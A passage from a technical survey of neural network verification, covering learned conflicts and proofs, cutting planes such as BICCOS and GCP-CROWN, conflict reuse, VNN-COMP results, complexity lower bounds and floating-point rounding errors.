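NeuralSAT still solved more queries than PICID on ACAS Xu, the only benchmark where Isac and colleagues could compare the two. It proved 135 queries UNSAT, against 95 for PICID, and was more than four times as fast on the UNSAT queries that all methods solved. This lead may not come from its learned clauses, since NeuralSAT also uses faster bounding methods, and its 2023 version split the inputs of small networks such as these. PICID did better on proofs. An independent checker confirmed 94 of its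 95 proofs and found a gap in the other. NeuralSAT's own checker confirmed 58 proofs and ran out of time or memory on 22, and there was no proof to check for the other 55 queries.

On the CERSYVE benchmark, PICID once reported UNSAT for a query that Marabou reported as SAT. Isac and colleagues classify PICID's answer as wrong and suspect rounding errors. Marabou checks each list of weights before adding it to a proof, and if the check fails, it leaves a marked gap. PICID's proof for the wrong answer contained such gaps, so a user could see that PICID had not proved UNSAT. The independent checker also rejected PICID's proofs for two other CERSYVE queries.

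Clause learning can make rounding errors more serious. In ordinary branch and bound, a wrong refutation removes one subproblem and everything below it. If the verifier turns the refutation into a short clause, the same error can also remove subproblems elsewhere in the tree, including one that contains a counterexample. PICID reduces this risk by attaching a proof to every clause, but this works only if the user checks the proof and treats an UNSAT answer as unproved when its proof has gaps.

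## Cutting planes and reuse across queries

A conflict clause rules out a combination of neuron phases, but it has no effect until the search has fixed all but one of its neurons in those phases. If the verifier turns the clause into a linear constraint and adds it to the relaxation, the constraint can tighten bounds earlier. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, or cut. It removes points from the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. The verifier can also reuse what it has learned in later queries, but only if they are suitably related to the first.

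### From refuted phases to a cut

Cuts use the same kind of phase variable as Venus, here called an indicator, which is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Let z_p be the indicator of p in the worked example (earlier sections used a plain z for a neuron's input). Since x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, two inequalities connect p to its indicator:

p ≤ 2·z_p
p ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − z_p)

The first inequality forces p to zero when z_p = 0, and the second gives p ≤ x1 + x2 when z_p = 1. The relaxation allows any value of z_p between 0 and 1. The upper bound on p is then highest where the two right-hand sides are equal, which gives (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, the chord of the triangle. The indicators therefore don't tighten the relaxation by themselves, but they let the verifier express facts about phases as linear constraints.

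Suppose the verifier has refuted a subproblem in which the neurons in a set A are active and those in a set I are inactive. Add up z over A and 1 − z over I. For whole-number indicators, the total equals the number of neurons only in the refuted combination, and every other combination gives at least one less. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, rearrange this into the cut

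Σ z over A − Σ z over I ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. In the example, the verifier refutes the subproblem with p inactive, so A is empty and the cut is −z_p ≤ −1, or z_p ≥ 1. Refuting the subproblem with p and q both active gives z_p + z_q ≤ 1.

The second cut can do more than its clause. Suppose the verifier has this cut and splits r first, which leaves two open halves with limits of 2.67 and 2.77. The clause "p is inactive or q is inactive" fixes no phase in either half, because both neurons are still undecided. The cut gives

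p + q ≤ 2·z_p + 2·z_q ≤ 2,

so the limits fall to 2.0 and 2.1, and the verifier refutes both halves. The same inequality would have refuted the root.

This cut also removes real behaviours of the network, whereas traditional cuts in integer programming remove no integer solutions. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both p and q are active, so z_p + z_q is 2. Removing that point is safe only because no input with both neurons active is a counterexample. Once such a cut is added, the limit on y applies to possible counterexamples, not to the network's outputs in general.

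### GCP-CROWN

β-CROWN and its predecessors had no way to use constraints on indicators, or constraints that combine neurons from distant layers. GCP-CROWN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, introduced, accepts any linear constraint on the inputs, outputs and indicators of neurons in any layers. It gives each cut a non-negative multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split. For the cut above, 1 − z_p − z_q is never negative at a possible counterexample, so adding a multiple of it to y keeps the limit valid. With a multiplier of 2 this gives

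y ≤ (p − 2·z_p) + (q − 2·z_q) + 0.1r + 2.

Neither bracket can be positive, so y is at most 2.1. The verifier tunes the multipliers on a GPU and doesn't need a linear-programming solver.

GCP-CROWN took its cuts from an integer-programming solver. The solver ran on the CPU with branching switched off, so that it only produced cuts, while the GPU searched the tree. In 2022, GCP-CROWN became the first verifier to solve every query in the oval20 benchmark, averaging less than 5 seconds per query, and it verified twice as many oval21 queries as the winner of the 2021 competition.

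The solver became the bottleneck on larger networks. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, it could not solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts.

### Shortening the cuts

Zhou and colleagues infer cuts from the search tree instead of using the solver. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. A cut that describes a whole path prunes nothing new in the same tree, and neither does a clause that negates a whole path.

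BICCOS therefore tries to remove neurons from each cut. It scores every split on the path by how much the bound improved when the search added that split. It keeps all splits with a positive multiplier and drops the low-scoring ones among the rest. It then bounds the subproblem again with only the remaining splits. If the verifier can still refute the subproblem, the shorter cut is valid.

In the tree from the previous section that splits r and then p, splitting r improved the limit from 3.1 to 2.67, and making p inactive improved it to 2.0. Neither split needs a positive multiplier, because both constraints already hold where the limit is largest, at (1, −1). BICCOS would drop r, which has the lower score, and find that the limit with only p inactive is still 2.0. It would then replace the cut z_p + z_r ≥ 1 with z_p ≥ 1.

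The difference matters in other subproblems. If only q is fixed as active, the relaxation's limit on y is 3.0, reached at (1, −1) with z_p = 0.5 and z_r = 0. This point violates even the longer cut, but adding that cut to the linear program lowers the limit only to 2.8, which is not enough. The shorter cut forces p to equal x1 + x2 and lowers the limit to 2.1.

BICCOS can also merge cuts. For example, z_p + z_r ≥ 1 rules out p and r both being inactive, and z_p ≥ z_r rules out p being inactive while r is active, so together they imply z_p ≥ 1. Branching fixes some indicators, but all subproblems share one unmodified set of cuts, and extra multipliers account for the splits.

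The search runs breadth-first because subproblems near the root have fewer phases to remove, and a short cut found early applies to every subproblem still open.

### Several shallow trees

Cuts are most useful in a tree other than the one that produced them, so BICCOS can begin with a multi-tree search. It tries several splits at each subproblem and grows a separate tree for each. In the example, a tree that splits p and q would produce the cut z_p + z_q ≤ 1, which refutes both halves of a tree that splits r.

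In the experiments, this phase had five rounds. In each round, BICCOS took the 50 open subproblems closest to refutation and produced 400 new ones. It then kept only the tree it had expanded most often and continued the ordinary search in that tree, using the cuts from all the trees.

### Measured effect of the cuts

The table shows the percentage of queries verified with each source of cuts. All versions ran on the same hardware and chose splits with FSB. The automatic version turns on multi-tree search and the integer solver's cuts depending on the size of the problem. The last column is an upper bound on what any verifier could prove.

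| Benchmark | No cuts | Solver's cuts | BICCOS cuts | BICCOS, multi-tree | Automatic | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
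| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

On oval22, most of the gain comes from the older method, which uses the solver's cuts. BICCOS cuts alone added two queries to the 20 verified without cuts, the solver's cuts added five, and the automatic version added six. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the solver produced no cuts, so the gains of six and five queries out of 200 are due to BICCOS.

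The ablation doesn't support the paper's claim that multi-tree search significantly boosts performance. The paper cites the 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv, but that result comes from the automatic version. Adding multi-tree search alone raised the share from 52.0% to 52.5%. Across the ten benchmarks in the ablation, it raised the share on two, lowered it on four and made no difference on four.

BICCOS cuts reduced the average number of subproblems from 63,810 to 18,614 on CNN-A-Adv and from 18,106 to 9,804 on CNN-B-Adv. The average barely changed on TinyImageNet (907 and 903) and rose from 1,566 to 26,609 on CNN-A-Mix-4. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts help less on some complex models. If the average includes the additional queries that BICCOS verified, the rise may also come from those queries, which were probably harder.

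Multi-tree search takes 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening the cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard queries. This extra time is wasted if ordinary branch and bound would settle the query at once. With a short time limit, the search may also end before the cuts have saved any time.

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested the cuts without GPU bounding. They collected cuts with BICCOS and passed them to the kind of integer-programming solver that Venus uses with its own dependency constraints. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster than Venus on all four benchmarks, even though Venus also splits the problem into several smaller integer programs.

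### When a conflict remains valid

A conflict is valid only for the region and the unwanted condition the verifier derived it for. Even within one query, a refutation inside a smaller input box does not apply to inputs outside the box. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) therefore describes a solver that shares a learned constraint between subproblems only if the constraint holds on the whole input domain.

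*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for reusing conflicts between queries. A second query refines a first if both concern the same network and the second's input region and set of unwanted outputs lie inside those of the first. Every conflict from the first query then holds for the second.

To prove this, suppose the second query had a counterexample with the forbidden phases. The same input would lie in the first query's region, produce the same phases, and give an output that is unwanted in the first query too. It would then be a counterexample to the first query, but the first query's result rules out any counterexample with those phases.

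In the worked example, the conflicts for y ≥ 2.5 remain valid for y ≥ 2.7 or for a smaller square, but not for y ≥ 2.0. The three clauses from the previous section ("p is active", "q is active" and "p and q are not both active") contradict each other, so a verifier that reused them for y ≥ 2.0 would wrongly report UNSAT, because y is 2.1 at (1, 1).

The condition also limits how much can be reused. If the first query was UNSAT, every refinement of it is UNSAT too, so the verifier doesn't need to run again. Inherited conflicts can help only when the first query ended with a counterexample or a timeout, and in both cases its search was usually incomplete.

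### Conflict reuse in Marabou

Elsaleh and colleagues added this kind of reuse to Marabou. Whenever Marabou refutes a subproblem, it stores the phases on the path as a conflict, without trying to shorten the list. At the start of a later query, it gives the SAT solver CaDiCaL the conflicts from every earlier query that the new one refines. At each node, after the usual bound propagation, CaDiCaL checks the current phases against these conflicts. It may find implied phases or a contradiction, and if it finds a contradiction, Marabou discards the subproblem.

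Even these long conflicts can save splits in a later query's tree. Suppose an earlier query refuted two subproblems, one with r inactive and p active, and the other with both inactive. When a later query makes r inactive, the SAT solver rules out both phases of p, so Marabou doesn't have to split p again.

The study covers three tasks that produce many related queries:

- **Robustness radius.** A search close to binary search looks for the largest pixel change that leaves a digit's classification the same. Each query inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger radius.
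- **Input splitting.** Marabou tries a query for 5 seconds and, if that fails, halves the widest input range. Both halves inherit the conflicts, and the time limit grows by half after each split. The queries come from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller.
- **Explanations.** The verifier looks for a small set of input features that fixes the network's classification of a traffic sign, whatever values the other features take. It frees groups of features and, when a group is too large, tries a smaller one.

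In the table, an effect is a discarded subproblem or an implied phase that resulted from an inherited conflict. The numbers of conflicts and effects are averages per task.

| Task | Inputs or queries | Mean time, no reuse | With reuse | Solved, no reuse | With reuse | Conflicts stored | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 1,000 | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 | 185 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
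| Input splitting | 491 | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 | 491 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanations | 70 | – | – | – | – | 92.1 | 2.3 |

Reuse made the radius search 1.35 times as fast and input splitting 1.92 times as fast. It barely changed the size of the explanations, which averaged 844.2 features with reuse and 848.5 without. After about the first 20 seconds of a run, reuse shortened the explanations sooner, but before that the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead.

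The stored conflicts had few effects, roughly one per 13 conflicts in the radius search, one per five in input splitting and one per 40 in the explanations. One effect can remove a large subtree, so even a few could save a lot of time. But if the counts are per task, each effect in input splitting would have to save about 24 seconds on average, while the procedure's first attempt lasts only five seconds.

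Some of the speedup may come from keeping the encoded network in memory between queries, which avoids setting up the solver again, rather than from inherited conflicts. The implementation can do this, but the paper doesn't say whether the version without reuse did too. Comparing two versions that both keep the network in memory, and differ only in whether they inherit conflicts, would isolate the effect of the conflicts.

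The results also depend on which queries are included. The input-splitting results exclude 189 of the 680 queries, which Marabou solved without splitting. The explanation results exclude 930 of the 1,000 inputs, which produced no reusable conflicts, so reuse could not have helped on them.

Elsaleh and colleagues suggest finding shorter conflicts as future work. The methods from the previous section could supply them, as could BICCOS. The two-line proof also covers BICCOS cuts, because each one rules out a refuted combination of phases. A verifier could therefore load old cuts into the relaxation of a refined query, though neither paper tests this. Doing so could tighten the bounds from the root, without waiting for the search to repeat most of an old path.

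### Reusing splits when the network changes

Developers often change a network slightly after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory or retraining it on a few inputs it got wrong. The new query doesn't refine the old one, because the same input can now produce different phases and a different output. The old refutations are therefore not guaranteed to hold, but the old splits may still be good choices.

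*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the splits from the old network's tree to verify a new network. Both networks must have the same architecture, so that every neuron split in the old tree also exists in the new network.

1. Reuse starts the new search from the leaves of the old tree. Together the leaves cover the whole input region, whatever the weights are. IVAN bounds each leaf on the new network and splits it further if the bound is too weak.
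2. Reordering starts from the root again but adjusts the branching heuristic, favouring neurons whose splits improved the bound on the old network.
3. Pruning removes splits that achieved little from the old tree. IVAN keeps the subtree below one half of such a split, discards the other and starts from the remaining leaves.

Suppose the weight of r in the worked example changes from 0.1 to 0.12, and the old proof was the nine-node tree that split r, then p, then q. That tree has five leaves, and all five bounds remain below 2.5, so reuse takes five bounding steps instead of nine. If IVAN also removes the split on r and keeps the subtree from its active half, three leaves remain: p inactive, p active with q inactive, and both active. Their highest bound is 2.12, so three steps are enough.

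In 2023, IVAN achieved a geometric mean speedup over verification from scratch of 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, where it split neurons, and 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu networks, where it split inputs. The largest speedup was 43 times. Starting from the old leaves skips only internal nodes, so if the tree stays the same, it can save at most just under half the bounding steps, as with BMiner. The larger speedups must therefore come mostly from better splits, which fits Ugare and colleagues' finding that reordering alone beat reuse alone in most experiments.

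## How large the gains are and where they stop

Most measurements so far come from researchers who compared a new method with one or two others on queries they selected themselves. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs many teams' tools on the same queries. Its results show which tools are strongest, but they are much weaker evidence of which splitting method is best.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

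Under the rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers divide its points on each benchmark by the best tool's points, so every benchmark contributes up to 100 to the final score, however many queries it has. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. Each team picks one of three rented machines of similar price, two with a GPU and one with 64 processor cores and no GPU.

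The 2025 regular track had 16 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The table shows eight of these tools. Wrong answers include SAT answers without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Score 2025 | Solved 2025 | Wrong 2025 | Score 2026 | Solved 2026 | Wrong 2026 |
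|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |

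The leading tools combine many techniques. α,β-CROWN uses GPU bound propagation with split multipliers, cutting planes and, on small networks, an integer-programming solver. Its developers added Clip-and-Verify in 2025. PyRAT encloses the network's possible values in zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a list of weighted error terms. Vibecheck, the newcomer in second place, combines bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and its own GPU branch and bound. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

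### Why a ranking doesn't isolate a heuristic

NeuralSAT's results show how much a ranking can change for reasons unrelated to the search method. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) ranked it last of eight tools in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. It then came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code. Unless the 2026 listing is out of date, the drop from second to fourth came entirely from new benchmarks, new rules and stronger competitors. PyRAT, which overtook it, had switched from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

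Penalties for wrong answers can also outweigh search performance. On the 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark, the tool ACT solved 178 of 186 queries but gave three wrong answers, so it scored lower than SobolBox, which solved 157. On a benchmark about distribution shifts, ACT solved 65 of 72 queries but scored zero because of seven wrong answers.

UNSAT counts can also include unproven answers. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports UNSAT when the sampled range contains no violation, which isn't a proof. The organisers count an UNSAT answer as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2025 SobolBox therefore had the third-highest number of UNSAT answers, 1,122, ahead of PyRAT, which does prove its answers.

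SuperSimple is the most useful entry for judging the value of splitting because it never splits. It runs a gradient-based attack, then bound propagation, and stops if neither settles the query. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 UNSAT proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Most SAT queries in the competition therefore need little more than an attack, and splitting matters mainly for UNSAT queries. Splitting probably accounts for only part of the 1,438-proof gap, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

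The gap also varies widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved, α,β-CROWN | Solved, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| malbeware (malware classifiers) | 150 | 150 | 149 |
| cora (image classifiers) | 180 | 152 | 147 |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| cifar100 (image classifiers) | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| Challenging Certified Training (image classifiers) | 60 | 38 | 11 |

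A better branching heuristic could hardly change the number of queries solved on malbeware. Splitting clearly helps on acasxu, but three tools solved every query there, so only running time or tree size can distinguish them.

Tuning is a further difference. NNV's developers choose a procedure for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings everywhere.

### What a fair test holds fixed

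A test of a branching heuristic should change only the heuristic and keep the verifier, bounding method, numerical precision and batch size the same. Both versions should run the same attack first and have the same hardware and time limit. The results should separate SAT from UNSAT queries and leave out any query that the verifier settles before its first split.

The measured gains also depend on the choice of queries. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries and then sampled 60 based on their running times, including 18 that had timed out after 1,000 seconds. This is a good way to get queries of varied difficulty for α,β-CROWN, but different queries might be hard for another tool. De Palma and colleagues' comparison of FSB with BaBSR had a similar problem, because it used queries selected to be difficult for BaBSR.

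Even a fair test can give different answers depending on the measure. Suppose heuristics A and B run on three queries with a limit of 100 seconds:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Query 2 | 10 s | 12 s |
| Query 3 | timeout | 80 s |
| Mean over solved queries | 5.5 s | 31.3 s |
| Mean with a timeout counted as 100 s | 37.0 s | 31.3 s |
| Mean over queries both solved | 5.5 s | 7.0 s |

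Heuristic A looks almost six times as fast as B when each heuristic's average covers only the queries it solved, because A's average leaves out the hard query. Counting each timeout as the full time limit favours B, but the size of the difference then depends on the limit. The average in the last row covers only the queries both heuristics solved, so it leaves out the extra query B solved. Readers need the number of solved queries and at least one of the last two averages to compare the heuristics.

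The same mistake can appear in a leaderboard. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* sorts results by time, so it places PyRAT, with 90.4 seconds and 15 verified queries, above a version of Clip-and-Verify with 98.4 seconds and 40 verified queries.

Node counts leave out the computation needed to choose a split, such as the dozens of trial subproblems a lookahead method may bound before adding two nodes to the tree. Running time includes this computation, but it also depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. The number of queries solved is easy to understand but changes only when a query crosses the time limit. It also doesn't determine the competition ranking, because all benchmarks count equally. In 2025 nnenum solved 1,596 queries and NNV solved 1,101, but NNV ranked higher because it competed on 15 benchmarks instead of 11.

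### Different tools solve different queries

A tool's total also doesn't show which queries it solved. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 networks, using 100 images per network. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. The table covers the 2,500 queries on handwritten-digit networks that use only ReLUs.

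| Tools | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|
| Five CPU tools | 1,913 | 42 |
| Three GPU tools | 2,308 | 948 |

A single weak tool could make the last column small even if the tools didn't complement one another. König therefore also calculated each tool's marginal contribution, the number of additional queries a group of tools solves when that tool joins it. A related measure, the Shapley value, averages this contribution over all orders in which the tools could join. König concluded that the best tools had different strengths and that none consistently dominated. On fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and a tool called PeregriNN each solved many queries that the other could not.

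König's evidence concerns older tools. In 2026 α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400, so it was at or near the top on almost every benchmark. It led Vibecheck by only 56 queries, but the totals don't show whether the two tools failed on the same queries.

König also describes a bias in comparing CPU tools with GPU tools. A CPU tool that uses one core can run 64 queries at once on a 64-core machine, whereas a GPU tool usually needs the whole GPU for one query. The competition times one query at a time, so it doesn't reward tools that can run many at once.

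### Why verification is NP-complete

No improvement in these tools can reduce their exponential worst case to polynomial time unless P = NP. The 2017 Reluplex paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem whose positive answers are easy to check. A SAT answer is easy to check because, given the phases of all neurons, a linear program can find an input that satisfies the query.

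One can show that the problem is also hard by turning any 3-SAT formula into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 such networks, half of them built from formulas with no solution. A network for v variables and c clauses has one hidden layer with c + 2v neurons, and the following construction has the same size.

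Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the clause "a or not b or c", add the neuron

ReLU(b − a − c).

If all inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output is y1 = 1 − (the sum of these neurons), so y1 ≥ 1 means that every clause is true. For each variable x, add two more neurons and compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

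This difference is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output, y2, is the sum of these differences. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. This means that a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

The construction also shows that a verifier behaves like a SAT solver on such a network. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the chord above ReLU(2x − 1) is x, so the relaxation allows the difference between x and ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for every x. If all inputs are 1/2, every clause neuron is zero as well, so the relaxed query has a solution even when the formula has none. Only splits can rule out this solution. Making ReLU(2x − 1) active forces x to be 1, and making it inactive forces x to be 0, so each split sets one variable to true or false.

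The result means that, unless P = NP, no splitting rule that is quick to compute can keep every search tree small when each bounding step is also quick. It doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The ACAS Xu queries originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query, so these queries are far from the worst case.

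### Trees that no heuristic can shrink

NP-completeness leaves open whether a small tree always exists but is hard to find. In integer programming, small trees don't always exist. Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021), constructed packing, covering and travelling-salesman problems for which every branch-and-bound tree has exponential size, even if the solver can split on combinations of variables with whole-number coefficients instead of single variables.

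This bound doesn't automatically apply to neural networks, because encoding a problem as a network can change its relaxation. Papers on verifiers usually cite NP-completeness and the upper limit of 2^N phase combinations rather than lower bounds. But for neuron splits with the triangle relaxation, one can prove a lower bound by adapting an integer program that Robert Jeroslow published in 1974.

Take an odd number n of inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let

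y = ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(xn) − ReLU(x1 + … + xn).

The query is whether y can reach n/2. Let P be the sum of the positive inputs and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Then y is the smaller of P and N. If k inputs are positive, P is at most k and N is at most n − k, so y is at most (n − 1)/2 and the answer is UNSAT.

A verifier with the triangle relaxation can't detect this at the root. When all inputs are 0, the relaxation lets each of the first n neurons output 1/2, which gives y = n/2. Splitting a few neurons doesn't help. The relaxation still allows y = n/2 if the active neurons have input 1, the inactive ones have input −1, and the rest share a value that makes all the inputs sum to zero. This is possible as long as at most (n − 1)/2 neurons are active and at most (n − 1)/2 are inactive. Splitting the last neuron doesn't help either, because its input is then zero,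 which both phases allow.

To refute a subproblem, the verifier must therefore have fixed at least (n + 1)/2 of the first n neurons in the same phase. Some patterns have exactly (n + 1)/2 neurons in one phase and the rest in the other. To refute the leaf that contains such a pattern, the verifier must have fixed the whole larger group, so that leaf can't contain another pattern of this kind. The tree then has at least as many leaves as there are such patterns, which is 705,432 for 21 inputs and about 540 billion for 41, whichever neuron the verifier splits first. Learning clauses doesn't avoid this, because each refutation can rule out at most one of these patterns.

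The argument about P and N takes only a few lines to prove the same query UNSAT for every n. The exponential growth therefore comes from this combination of relaxation and splits rather than from the query. To avoid it, a verifier would need a different kind of reasoning, possibly cutting planes or constraints on several neurons.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better bounds from single-neuron relaxations can't remove the need for splits either. For given bounds l and u, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) Any other convex relaxation of the neuron alone is therefore at least as loose, and solving the linear program exactly gives the tightest bound this approach can offer.

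In the worked example that limit is 3.1, while the true maximum is 2.1. The bounds on the three hidden neurons are already exact, so they can't be tightened. No solver that relaxes each neuron separately can refute y ≥ 2.5 at the root, whatever lower slopes it uses.

Salman, Yang and colleagues measured this gap on real networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They used more than 22 years of CPU time to solve the best single-neuron relaxation exactly on digit and colour-image classifiers. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the verifiers that need less compute and the attacks. Faster bounding methods have since greatly reduced the compute needed to use such relaxations, but they can't make the triangle smaller.

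Splitting gets past the barrier because the verifier relaxes each half separately, and the union of two convex sets need not be convex. At x1 = x2 = 1, the root relaxation allows q to be anything from 0 to 1. After a split on q, both halves require q = 0 there. But the split removes only this neuron's error, and a verifier that has to split k neurons on every path must bound 2^k leaves. Joint constraints also get past the barrier, as p + q ≤ x1 + 1 did when it gave the limit of 2.1.

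### What a faster verifier gains

If every additional split that a proof needs doubles the size of the tree, making a verifier ten times as fast allows log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more splits on each path. A thousandfold speedup allows about ten more, and raising the time limit from 1,000 seconds to a week allows about nine.

The family of networks above comes close to this. Going from 21 to 23 inputs multiplies the minimum number of leaves by 3.8, and going from 21 to 25 multiplies it by 14.7. If a verifier can only just handle 21 inputs, a version ten times as fast can handle 23 but not 25.

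Doubling is the worst case. If each split immediately closes one half, as the split on p does in the worked example, the tree grows by only two nodes per split. With 30 splits on the longest path, such a tree has 61 nodes, while a tree that leaves both halves open at every split has more than two billion. A constant speedup therefore helps much more when the heuristic finds lopsided splits. Reducing the depth of a full tree from 30 to 20 has the same effect as a thousandfold speedup, so the choice of split can matter more than faster hardware, at least on queries where a good choice exists.

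The same arithmetic supports using several tools. In the pessimistic case, a verifier given half as much time can make about one fewer split per path. This is a small loss if a second tool can use that time on queries that are hard for the first.

### Fewer exact neurons

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, argue that giving branch and bound more time is an inefficient way to settle complex queries, because the number of subproblems a verifier can process grows in proportion to the time limit, while the number it needs grows exponentially. They expect complex queries when a network wasn't trained to be easy to verify, or when a property covers the network's behaviour over a large region instead of around one input.

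Even networks trained for verification can reach this limit. When Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on the 60,000 queries mentioned above, 2,994 (5%) timed out after 1,000 seconds. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks.

Liao and colleagues replace a few large searches with many small integer programs. In a partial program, only selected neurons are exact, with indicators that must be 0 or 1, and the others keep the usual relaxation. In the worked example, making q exact lowers the limit on y from 3.1 to 3.0, and making both p and q exact lowers it to 2.1. The solver can prove UNSAT with r still relaxed, so it considers at most four phase combinations instead of eight.

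The difficulty is choosing the neurons. A global score such as BaBSR rates each neuron's general influence on the bound. A solution-aware score instead uses the solution of the relaxed problem for the specific bound the verifier is trying to improve. In the worked example, a score based on the error at that solution would pick q, as the directional relaxation gap did.

Solution-aware scoring matched the accuracy of earlier partial programs with about a sixth as many exact neurons. Going from 48 exact neurons to 8 would reduce the worst-case number of phase combinations from about 280 trillion to 256. Liao and colleagues also found that the best score for selecting the neurons was worse than global scores for deciding which of them to branch on first. This is probably because the relaxed solution moves during the search, as it did after the split on q in the example.

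Hybrid MILP first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit, then tries the undecided queries with partial programs, which encode only some neurons exactly. It reduced the number of undecided queries by up to 40%, leaving 8% to 15% undecided, and took 46 to 417 seconds per query on average. The largest networks tested had about 20,000 neurons and two million parameters. Solving time can still grow exponentially because the solver branches on the exact neurons, and if too few are exact, the program can finish without settling the query. Larger networks may be out of reach because even a single linear program can take too long to solve, as it did for GCP-CROWN's solver on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

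### Rounding errors

These arguments assume exact arithmetic. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a verifier can compute a limit that is slightly too low and discard a subproblem that contains a counterexample.

Suppose the query in the worked example is whether y can reach 2.1. The correct answer is SAT, because y is exactly 2.1 at (1, 1). If the verifier splits p and then q, the two leaves where p is active each have an upper limit of 2.1. In single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic, both limits come out as about 2.0999999. If the verifier compares them with a threshold of 2.1 stored in double precision, it discards both leaves. It also discards the leaf where p is inactive, which has an upper limit of 2.0, and so wrongly reports UNSAT.

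Running the network in single precision also gives about 2.0999999 at (1, 1), so whether this input counts as a counterexample depends on whether the query is about the mathematical function or the program that computes it.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard searched systematically for inputs where rounding changes the result and found adversarial images for inputs that a complete verifier had declared robust. They also built networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong answers.

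Such errors are more likely in large searches, because a proof with a million refuted subproblems is correct only if all million refutations are correct. A verifier also stops working on a subproblem as soon as its limit falls below the threshold, so some refutations may have very small margins. SAT answers are safer because another program can check them by running the network on the proposed input.

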